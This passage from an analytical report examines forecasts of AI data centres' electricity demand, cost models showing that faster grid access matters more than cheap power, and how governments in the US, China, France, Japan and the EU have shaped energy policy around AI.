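| All electricity use | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh | 5,400 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

AI accounts for at least two-thirds of the growth in data centre demand. But more than 90% of the growth in the world's electricity demand comes from everything else, including industry, electric cars and air conditioning.

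The newest projection is the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of the *World Energy Outlook* that the agency published on 19 November. It puts data centres' electricity use at roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If total demand is unchanged, their share of the growth would rise to about 9.5%.

For its Base Case, the IEA takes the technology industry's estimates of how many servers manufacturers have shipped and will ship over the next five years, and calculates how much electricity those servers will use. Shipments of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's calculations, matter most because each one draws so much power. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship 2.2 times as many accelerators in 2030 as in 2025, and by then companies install about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling.

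With this method, the IEA does not need to guess how many questions people will ask a chatbot in 2030. Its weakness is that it depends on the industry's own sales projections.

The IEA also publishes a high case, Lift-Off, in which people adopt AI faster and manufacturers and grid operators gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the 2025 edition of this case, data centre demand tripled by 2030. The IEA now expects Lift-Off to stay closer to the Base Case for the next few years, mainly because the supply of equipment can't grow that fast. Turbines, transformers and grid connections take years to get, but the tightest limit the IEA describes is the supply of computer memory.

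AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The leading chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, and each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to open. Analysts cited by the IEA think that until late 2027, memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, which is roughly what the Base Case requires. A sudden surge in demand for AI would therefore raise chip prices long before it raised electricity use much above the Base Case projection.

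The IEA sees more room for electricity demand to exceed its forecast after 2030, because new factories and power lines will be operating by then.

These projections are of limited use for the test of need. The Base Case accounts for bottlenecks, so it estimates how much electricity data centres will get, which may be less than they would use if power were plentiful. The gap between Lift-Off and the Base Case doesn't isolate the effect of power, because Lift-Off removes the limits on chips, equipment and grid connections at once.

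### A small share of the world and a large share of Virginia

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that China's electricity demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026, supported by manufacturing and electric car charging. China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, so this would add roughly 550 TWh. That is more than the Base Case adds for all the world's data centres in five years, so AI is a small part of national power planning for a country growing at that rate.

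AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in electricity demand in the United States, where demand was nearly flat for a long time. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American demand will grow by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Starting from about 4,300 TWh, that adds around 450 TWh in five years. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the IEA's 2025 report, which expected the United States and China together to account for almost 80% of the world's increase in data centre demand. If the United States accounted for half of the world's increase, or about 230 TWh, data centres would make up about half of the growth in American demand.

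Estimates of data centres' share of growth in American electricity demand vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) considers a quarter plausible for the rest of the decade. He notes that many forecasters expect between a half and three-quarters, and that the IEA's 2025 figure was 62% for 2023 to 2030. Forecasters disagree partly about how much electricity data centres will use, and partly about how much demand new heat pumps, cars and factories will add.

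The load is even more concentrated within countries. Chen and colleagues projected that six large American technology companies, which together used about 118 TWh of electricity in 2024, would use between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, or about 1% of the world's electricity. Fewer than ten regions would supply nearly two-thirds of the companies' electricity. The researchers also built an index that compares data centre demand with each region's generating capacity. A value above 0.25 means that a region may need new power lines or extra plants for peak hours. Ireland is close to 0.5, Oregon is above 0.25, and Virginia, Nebraska and Washington are between 0.20 and 0.30. Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10.

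These figures assume that the companies expand their sites by 15, 25 or 35%, depending on the scenario. The researchers also used language models to identify AI sites from company reports and news coverage, and this method may have missed or misplaced some. The ranking of regions is easier to believe because it mostly reflects where data centres already are. Data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to Lovins.

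### Why forecasts for the same year disagree

The electricity that AI uses is a product of several quantities, none of which anyone can predict well:

$$\text{electricity} = \text{tasks} \times \text{energy per task} \times \text{overhead}$$

The overhead, which covers cooling and losses inside the building, is about 1.1 to 1.2 in the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 in older ones. The number of tasks and the energy per task are far less certain. If two forecasters differ by a factor of two on each of three quantities, their totals can differ by a factor of eight, even if both made reasonable assumptions.

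The energy AI needs for a given task is falling, but people are giving it tasks that need more energy. Google reported that the energy for a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. The IEA estimates that using AI to answer every ordinary internet search in the world with a short text would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short answer. A forecaster who expects people to keep asking short questions will therefore get a much lower total than one who expects them to run agents for hours.

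McKinsey projected a 441% increase in data centre loads between 2023 and 2030. Applying that increase to Lovins's figure for average use in 2023 would give about 1,900 TWh in 2030, twice the IEA's Base Case.

Some high forecasts start from lists of planned projects. In Texas, large users waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, had asked for about 63 GW in December 2024. The total was 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW by January 2026. By comparison, the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. The IEA warns that such lists are an unreliable guide to demand, because developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of the projects.

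The best-known failed forecast dates from 1999, when the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that a strong economy would therefore need many more coal plants. Senior officials believed such claims, and companies built hundreds of power plants that turned out to be unnecessary, at great cost to investors. In 2024, even after the AI boom had begun, data centres used only about 4.5% of American electricity.

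The 1999 forecast went wrong partly because engineers kept making computers more efficient. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that American data centres used about the same amount of electricity throughout the 2010s, even though people used them far more. The forecast also came from an industry that wanted to sell coal, much as OpenAI's warning about an "electron gap" came from a company that wanted cheap power.

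Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency and renewable power, thinks the same mistake is happening again and could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. Part of his case is now out of date. In May 2025 he wrote that AI's effect on American electricity demand was barely visible, and that AI used about 11% of the electricity in the world's data centres. The IEA has since estimated that AI-focused data centres used nearly a third of the total in 2025, although that figure covers whole buildings and may include work other than AI. Electricity use at those data centres grew by 50% that year, so efficiency gains are not cancelling out the growth in use the way they did in the 2010s.

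His warning about overbuilding still holds even if AI demand is large, because power plants last for decades and the companies that asked for them may leave or fail. The main American credit-rating agencies gave a similar warning in 2024. A mistaken forecast could also start a real race if each government believed the other's estimate of how much power AI would need. Both would build for demand that never arrived, and each would take the other's construction as proof that the forecast was right.

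### Does power limit AI?

Most people in this dispute accept that American data centres wait a long time for power. They disagree about the cause and about whether the wait reduces total AI compute.

Buyers' behaviour supports the view that power is the tightest limit. "Power rules everything right now," a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues, adding that a site with power would find customers whatever the price of its electricity. Power plants in the United States took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007.

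Others reply that companies can get power if they pay enough, and can afford to. Newkirk and colleagues model a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that draws 7.3 kW on average. With cooling, each chip needs about 1 kW and rents for $2.40 an hour. Electricity costs about 2% of the rent at the grid price they use for Houston, 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and about 11% at 27 cents, their estimate for an off-grid solar plant in West Texas. A data centre could therefore survive a fivefold increase in its electricity price that would put a steel mill out of business.

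A third explanation is that the United States has trouble delivering electricity, which generating more would not fix by itself. New power plants have to wait for grid connections too. Among American projects larger than 20 MW in 2024, the median wait was 30 months for approval and another 35 months before the plant could operate. Ordering more plants may therefore lengthen the queue before shortening it. Operators also need transformers and skilled workers, and both are scarce.

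Chip supply may still limit AI's growth more than electricity does. If memory makers can supply only enough for 25 GW of AI servers a year, extra electricity cannot raise the amount added worldwide above that. Money may also be a limit, as the IEA estimates that data centres will require $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay for out of their own funds. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition and other local concerns blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

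These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different scales. Memory limits how many AI chips the world gets each year, while power helps determine where they go. If a company can't plug its chips in near Washington, it can send them to Texas or Abu Dhabi. A government that speeds up its grid connections during the memory shortage therefore attracts chips that would otherwise have gone to another country, without adding much to the world's total. This gives countries a reason to compete over electricity even if none of them is running out of it. That reason will weaken if memory becomes plentiful again, and it applies less to China, because American export controls prevent it from buying the best chips.

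### Carnegie's model of a 100 MW data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what speed is worth by building a financial model of the same data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre draws 100 MW, which is large but about half of what OpenAI's Abilene site was using in late 2025. They assume that a big technology company pays for it from its own cash, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, rents out each chip for $10 an hour and keeps the chips 70% busy.

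The model adds up twelve years of revenue, subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and includes a value for the business at the end. Money that arrives later counts for less. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it starts with its own gas turbines. For the United States, the life-cycle value comes to roughly $10 billion. The researchers then changed one input at a time:

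| Change to the US data centre | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

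At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. Opening a year late costs much less than that, because the company still earns the money, only later. A loss of $543 million is about what an investor would lose by receiving $10 billion a year late at an interest rate of 5.7%:

$$10 - \frac{10}{1.057} \approx 0.54\ \text{billion dollars}$$

Electricity is a small cost by comparison. The model uses an American price of 7.5 cents per kWh. Even if the site drew its full 100 MW all year, its bill would be

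$$100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$0.075 \approx \$66\ \text{million a year}$$

Doubling the price of electricity would add at most $66 million a year, less than 3% of revenue. Chips account for most of the cost, and their price is about the same everywhere. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant.

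Dividing the cost of a year's delay by the cost of doubled electricity gives the most a company should pay for speed:

$$\frac{543}{441} \approx 1.23$$

The company could pay about 123% more for electricity over the life of the site and be no worse off than if it had waited a year for the normal price. It should therefore choose a Texas site with power at 15 cents today over the same site with power at 7.5 cents next year. The two options would be equally good if today's price were about 16.7 cents. For each month saved, the company could pay roughly 10% more for electricity. It could pay even more if it needed the expensive power only until its grid connection arrived.

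### How long each country takes

Speed matters to governments because it varies so much between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time to power for a typical large project as follows:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids, and some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead. A delay of 18 months, the difference between the United States and Germany, would cost the American site $877 million.

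The UAE ranks first overall, with a site worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, though this baseline leaves out the effects of the 2026 war in the Gulf. The ranking changes easily. With another year's delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If American projects opened nine months sooner, the United States would rank first.

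These times start when a project has all its main permits and has confirmed its source of power, and end when the first chips run, about a year before the site reaches full capacity. The 24-month figure for the United States also assumes a helpful state such as Texas. It leaves out the time from a developer's first idea to securing permits and power, when some of the worst delays may happen.

Comparisons of individual projects also need care. OpenAI started the first phase at Abilene in 13 months, while the American company Colt needed six years for a smaller site in Mumbai. But Colt's six years run from the purchase of the land, so they include work that the country estimates leave out.

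### How far to trust the model

The researchers relied mostly on public data, although companies keep much of the relevant information secret. They warn that many of their assumptions are debatable and that the general pattern is more useful than any particular figure. The estimates for delays support that warning. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million, with no obvious business reason for the middle period to cost so much less. The true cost of a year's delay could easily be higher or lower than $543 million.

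The result also depends on AI earning a lot of money. If a data centre is worth less, delaying it costs less, but its electricity bill stays the same. If the site's value fell by about 19%, a year's delay would cost no more than doubling the electricity price. The researchers estimate that a 5% rise in revenue increases the value by about 8.5%. If a fall works the same way, revenue would have to drop only about 11% to reduce the value by that much, for example if rents fell from $10 to $8.90 an hour. Even if the site lost half its value, a company should still be willing to pay about 60% more for electricity to open a year sooner. But delay would no longer clearly be the biggest cost, and a country with cheap power would have a better chance of attracting data centres.

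The model leaves out China, where chips are in shorter supply than power, so it doesn't show whether speed matters there. It also describes how companies choose sites, so a high value for speed explains why companies hurry but doesn't show that governments are racing.

### A check from off-grid power

In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues studied a similar choice for an American site with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW. The site could wait for a grid connection, build its own gas plant with diesel backup, or build solar panels and batteries. They tested locations across the continental United States, simulated the weather and the site's demand hour by hour, and sized each off-grid plant to meet full demand in 99% of hours.

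The grid was generally the cheapest option when the cost of waiting was excluded. Solar power could be very expensive because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but solar cost 21 cents per kWh in Colorado and 61 cents in California.

They then added the value of the computing that the chips could have done while the site waited for power:

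$$\text{adjusted cost} = \frac{\text{cost of power} + \text{value of lost computing}}{\text{electricity delivered}}$$

Costs and electricity count for less the later they come. At $2.40 per chip-hour, a year's wait adds

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times \$2.40 \approx \$2.1\ \text{billion}$$

This reversed the ranking in most places:

| Source of power | Time to build or connect | Locations where it is cheapest | The same, if gas takes three years |
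|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | About 55% |
| Own gas plant | About 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | 15% | 9% |

The solar figures are for a design that runs on direct current throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so this design avoids converting the electricity to alternating current and back, and costs 18% less on average than a conventional one.

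The study supports Carnegie's main finding that speed can outweigh the price of power, but probably overstates by how much. Newkirk and colleagues count the whole rent of the idle chips as lost. That is right if the company already owns the chips and could rent them out elsewhere. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the most expensive equipment usually arrives near the end of construction. A company that expects a delay can therefore often buy its chips later. In their model, a year's delay costs less than a quarter of a year's revenue.

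Combining the two studies gives a more cautious answer. Off-grid solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kWh, or 3.6 times Carnegie's American grid price. If getting power a year sooner justifies paying 123% more for it, paying the extra 260% makes sense only if solar power arrives about two years before a grid connection. Since the solar plant takes two years to build, the grid connection would have to take at least four. A wait that long is realistic in the slowest states. In East Texas, which has cheap electricity and a three-year wait, the grid is the better choice both by this calculation and in the study's own results.

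Newkirk and colleagues also lacked good national data on how long data centres wait to connect to the grid, so they used connection times for power plants. A data centre that agrees to use less power in busy hours might connect much sooner. They based the two-year solar schedule on earlier work and advice from industry experts. It might be too short if hundreds of companies needed panels, batteries and electricians at once.

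So far, American developers have mostly chosen gas for on-site generation. The IEA expects gas plants at data centres to reach between 15 and 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, these plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the site uses, and turbines are hard to get. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas will be faster than a grid connection at large scale. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American projects. Still, no company would build that much spare capacity if it could easily get a grid connection. These projects are better evidence of need than any model, because the companies are spending their own money.

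### Speed more than quantity

AI's need for electricity is therefore real in particular places and over the next few years. The forecasts show little sign that large countries will be unable to generate enough electricity for AI, but under the cost models companies have strong reason to pay heavily for early access to it. Competition is likely to be much more over how soon a site can start running than over how many terawatt-hours a country produces.

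Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to remove delays and avoid energy subsidies. Shortening the wait for a 100 MW site by a year would be worth about half a billion dollars to its owner. That is more than the owner would gain from a subsidy that halved the electricity price, and the subsidy would also cost taxpayers money every year.

Several developments could overturn this conclusion. If AI earned much less than investors expect, companies would have time to wait for cheap power, and low prices would attract data centres as they now attract aluminium smelters. If memory makers expanded faster than power companies, chips could pile up in warehouses in many countries at once. The total quantity of electricity would then limit AI, and building more power plants would directly increase compute. The clearest warning would be a nationwide shortage in which data centres could not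 get power even at several times the normal price, although grid connections were working well.

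## Government policies

A government can do much to help data centres open sooner without building anything. It can shorten environmental reviews, lease out public land or change the rules for joining the grid, all at little cost to the treasury. Judging by the cost models, companies would probably value such help more than cheap electricity. But a government that only wants investment would offer the same help, so faster permits alone are weak evidence that a country is competing in an energy race. Public money and legal compulsion are stronger evidence, especially when a government justifies them by pointing to a rival.

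### American orders and the plan that names China

President Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) describes energy security as "an increasingly crucial theater of global competition" and refers to hostile foreign actors, but it mentions neither AI nor China. Trump expected energy demand from "the next generation of technology", which presumably includes AI, to make the shortage worse. Much of his reasoning concerned high prices and the previous administration's policies.

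The emergency lets federal agencies use faster procedures under water and wildlife law. Agencies must also tell the president if they think they need to use the Defense Production Act or compulsory purchase of land. The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. It leaves out wind and sunlight, although China's recent build-out relied heavily on both. A president who mainly wanted to match China's new capacity would have had good reason to include them.

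*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid, and says that American dominance "depends on changing this troubling trend". This is the clearest official statement that a government wants more electricity for AI because a rival has been expanding its supply.

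On the day he signed a permitting order, Trump promised in a speech that the United States would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. In 2024, China had added more than eight times as much as the United States. The order itself contains no capacity target and does not mention China.

Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers data centres that add more than 100 MW of electricity demand for AI, along with the power lines, substations and gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal equipment that serve them. Trump told agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review and to offer them federal land, including land on military bases. He also told the Commerce Department to launch a financial support programme, which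 could include loans, grants, tax incentives and contracts to buy a project's output.

If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the government does not control the project. Washington could therefore pay up to 49% of the cost of a power plant for a data centre without that payment triggering an environmental review. But the whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to supply the money. The order replaced one on AI infrastructure that President Joe Biden had signed in January 2025, so federal interest in building data centres faster predates the Action Plan.

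The American Action Plan and the speech name China but are not binding, while the two executive orders, which bind federal agencies, do not mention it. The best evidence that the United States was reacting to China therefore comes from texts that committed the government to very little. The omission from the orders does not prove that China was unimportant to the people who wrote them, because lawyers write executive orders to survive in court.

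In September 2025 the US Energy Department started a programme called Speed to Power, which it said would provide the electricity needed to win the global AI race and to meet growing demand from manufacturing. The first step was a request for information from industry, with no funding attached (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative, Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects*, 2025).

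In *Powering America's AI Future*, a web page for developers, the Department of Energy argues that whichever nation leads in AI controls technological progress, economic development and military power. By Samuel Huntington's reasoning, a government that believes this should compete over AI's inputs, though chips are as much an input as electricity is.

### Waiting for new connection rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator, is largely responsible for the rules for joining the high-voltage grid. Semafor (2025) reported that in October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider giving priority to large users that can quickly raise or lower their demand. In its letter of the same month, OpenAI asked for a similar arrangement.

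On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules within 60 days or propose better ones. It asked them to consider changes including faster studies, clearer costs, provision for on-site generation and new kinds of service for flexible users. FERC said this would help the United States lead "the global AI race", but it also mentioned affordable power and bringing back factory jobs.

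Federal regulators' orders to grid operators did not go as far as the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, by the law firm Foley, points out that the orders did not change any tariff, the document that sets an operator's prices and terms.

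PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, had already drawn up its own plan. The plan would have let it cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

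Grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November. PJM now proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A combined review makes sense when a developer plans a data centre and a power plant for the same area, because the plant may remove the need for a new line. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand or clearer costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five separate plans.

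More than a year after Wright's request, the process had produced a set of proposals. China can plan its grid nationally, but American law divides authority among the federal government, the states and regional operators, so a president who declares a race may still have to wait for them to act.

Trump has also used emergency powers. In August 2026 he declared a second emergency, over the security of the large plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). In October, a federal order intended to prevent blackouts allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use their own back-up supplies. These customers could include data centres, as Combs noted in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). The government was thus prepared to put the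 rest of the grid ahead of AI when power ran short.

### Who pays for the power

Electricity bills became a political problem for the American data-centre build-out in 2026. Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. Seven companies signed it on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (EPA, 2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centres need and to pay for the infrastructure (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

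More than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) claims that the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. It cites savings for customers, including at least $1.4 billion over 15 years from one Indiana utility's contracts with Amazon and Alphabet. Many of these savings are forecasts, and the 80% measures how much power the signatories deliver, not how many customers have seen lower bills.

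*Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and that analysts warned bills could rise by 40%. A House of Representatives committee unanimously passed a similar bill that month, but it would only require state regulators to consider making data centres cover their own costs.

Even a binding rule might not fully protect households, because data centres can pay their full cost of service and still raise other customers' bills. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes a study for Virginia's legislature, which found that data centres there were already paying their full cost. The study estimated that future demand could add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical household's costs at the state's main utility, because the region would have to build more plants and lines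 for everyone and its electricity would become more expensive.

The White House wants companies to pay, which is important for the test of effort because a government in an arms race pays for its own warships. Craig Glazer also makes a wartime comparison in an Atlantic Council article summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise* (2026). He recalls that the United States expanded its power facilities to produce war supplies in the Second World War, and that New Deal agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority extended access to electricity. He thinks permitting delays and competition for land would make a repeat harder today.

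One possible exception is a federal intervention in PJM's power market in January 2026. Dallas Express reported that people expected it to lead to the largest construction of power plants in American history, with technology companies covering the cost. If that happens, the government will have organised the construction without paying for most of it.

### China's plans and their dates

China's best-known policy for data centres is Eastern Data, Western Computing, which sends computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with spare land and cheap energy. The government outlined it in May 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and the October 2022 US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so neither can have caused it.

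Pochelyntsev (2026) writes in *The Race to Power AI*, a commentary in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, that building and running a data centre in western China costs 50 to 70% as much as in the east. Planners therefore want to move training and data storage west and keep services that must answer quickly near their users. The west received a large share of China's new computing capacity during the 2021–2025 five-year plan.

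In December 2023, China's planning agency directed officials to plan computing and power together, and set a target of 80% green electricity for new data centres in the national hubs by 2025. Nationwide, however, coal supplies about 70% of the electricity data centres use, according to an IEA estimate cited by Pochelyntsev. The two figures may be compatible, since they cover different sites and companies can meet green targets by buying certificates. But data centres in western China evidently still depend considerably on older sources of power.

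The current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and official projections for its final year are striking. Li and Chi (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, report that Chinese computing centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption. Officials expect about 800 TWh in 2030, or roughly 6%. Li and Chi also quote a reference forecast of 649 TWh for American data centres in 2030, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Energy Department. Together the two countries would use

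$$800 + 649 = 1{,}449\ \text{TWh}$$

in 2030, about half as much again as the IEA expects for the whole world. The definitions may differ, but it looks as if both governments are working with higher forecasts than the IEA's.

Even China's high projection does not imply that AI drives its power policy. The percentages imply that total Chinese demand will grow from about 10,600 TWh to 13,300 TWh. Computing centres would account for

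$$\frac{800 - 170}{13{,}300 - 10{,}600} \approx 23\%$$

of the increase. More than three-quarters of the growth would come from everything else, which the test of effort leaves out.

Local governments have added their own incentives. At a conference in August 2026, Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities in Inner Mongolia, signed deals for 13 projects worth 136.1 billion yuan ($20.3 billion) with companies that included ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon, according to Li and Chi. American states and European regions compete for data centres in similar ways.

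The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. Companies that switched to Chinese chips had complained about the cost of electricity, because these chips need more of it than Nvidia's for the same work. China was using its surplus of electricity to make up for a shortage of good chips. The discounts were a response to American limits on chips and had little to do with American power stations.

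China responded to the American Action Plan with an offer to other countries. Days after that plan appeared, China published its own, which called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Latitude Media that Beijing was deliberately contrasting its approach with the American one.

### France, Japan and the European Union

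France has surplus electricity and wants data centres to use it. In February 2025 the government presented a €109 billion investment plan for AI infrastructure, along with faster permits and a list of sites prepared for construction. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France to investors by contrasting it with Trump's energy policy of "drill, baby, drill". In France, he said, they could just "plug, baby, plug", because the electricity was already available.

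Most of the €109 billion planned for France was to come from investors. *Great Power Competition*, a survey of national electricity strategies by McGeady and Riess for CSIS, describes a €50 billion campus planned with the United Arab Emirates and a €10 billion one planned by the British company Fluidstack. Together, these two projects make up more than half of the total. The French government promised to increase electricity generation by 2% a year over the long term and plans six new reactors. Two percent of France's 2024 output of roughly 540 TWh is about 11 TWh, enough for one 1 GW data centre but not two.

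France also exported a net 89 TWh in 2024, enough to supply about 14 such sites. But its neighbours now use that electricity. If data centres in France took most of it, those countries would have to generate more themselves or buy it elsewhere. That would be rivalry as the five tests define it, though between trading partners, who can respond by building more generating capacity. McGeady and Riess think that France's power supply is very strong, and that its harder task is to get advanced chips and develop a more dynamic technology industry.

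Japan has changed its policy more sharply. It shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and for years its official plans aimed to reduce reliance on nuclear power. Its latest energy strategy drops that language and calls for the greatest possible use of nuclear and renewable energy. The industry ministry supports restarting idle reactors and building new ones at existing sites.

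McGeady and Riess treat this as a result of the AI boom. Timing and quantity suggest that AI was only one reason. Japan restarted its first reactor under the new safety rules in 2015, and it has long wanted to import less fuel. The IEA estimate that McGeady and Riess cite has Japanese data centres using 16 TWh more by 2030, which two large reactors could supply:

$$2 \times 1\ \text{GW} \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 15.8\ \text{TWh}$$

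AI probably made an unpopular policy easier for Japan to defend. Japan also offers incentives to companies that put data centres in regions with surplus renewable power, and it requires data centres to report how much electricity they use. A government that only wanted to outbuild a rival would have little need for the reporting requirement.

Among government programmes, the European Union's has produced the least so far. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced four AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, and a €20 billion fund. The programme was still at the planning stage twenty-one months later, when she told EU leaders that Europe planned seven centres for about €30 billion, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*.

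The gigafactories would not need much power by American standards. The Commission envisaged about 100,000 advanced chips in each. At 2 kW per chip, the figure for OpenAI's Abilene site, seven gigafactories would draw about 1.4 GW, less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone had planned for its first six Stargate sites. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that an EU envoy has since proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Europe does not yet have the power plants this would require. A target for market share is more like a race than a spending target is, because Europe can reach it only by building faster than others do.

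### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States brought several allies together in a declaration called Pax Silica, after the silicon in computer chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the start, and India and some Gulf states joined in 2026. The State Department describes it as a partnership covering the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. The stated aim is to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use it for coercion, and most observers take this to mean China.

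Pax Silica resembles the coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposed, but its membership criteria are looser. It is good evidence that the US government sees AI's inputs as a matter for alliances. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, compared the role of computing in this century to that of oil and steel in the last. But the declaration does not require any member to build a power plant or supply another with electricity. It lists energy but gives more attention to minerals and chips, as the theory would predict, since members can ship those to each other.

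### Governments that hold back

Several governments have turned data centres away, which few would do if they believed that electricity for AI decided national power. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, then cautiously reopened applications and in 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four operators, less than the single 100 MW site in Carnegie's model. It has since promised to make room for at least 300 MW more. Singapore has little land and imports almost all its fuel, so its limits on data centres don't show how interested it is in AI. It has also signed Pax Silica.

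In February 2022 the Dutch government suspended permits for the largest data centres, defined as covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 MW. Meta's plan for a huge site at Zeewolde had met strong local opposition. The government later confined such sites to two northern municipalities. It was concerned about land use and the share of the country's renewable power that one company might use.

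Both decisions predate ChatGPT, so the governments may not have known what they were giving up. Ireland's policy is better evidence, because the regulator tightened the rules in 2025, when the boom was well under way. Data centres' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could take it to 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

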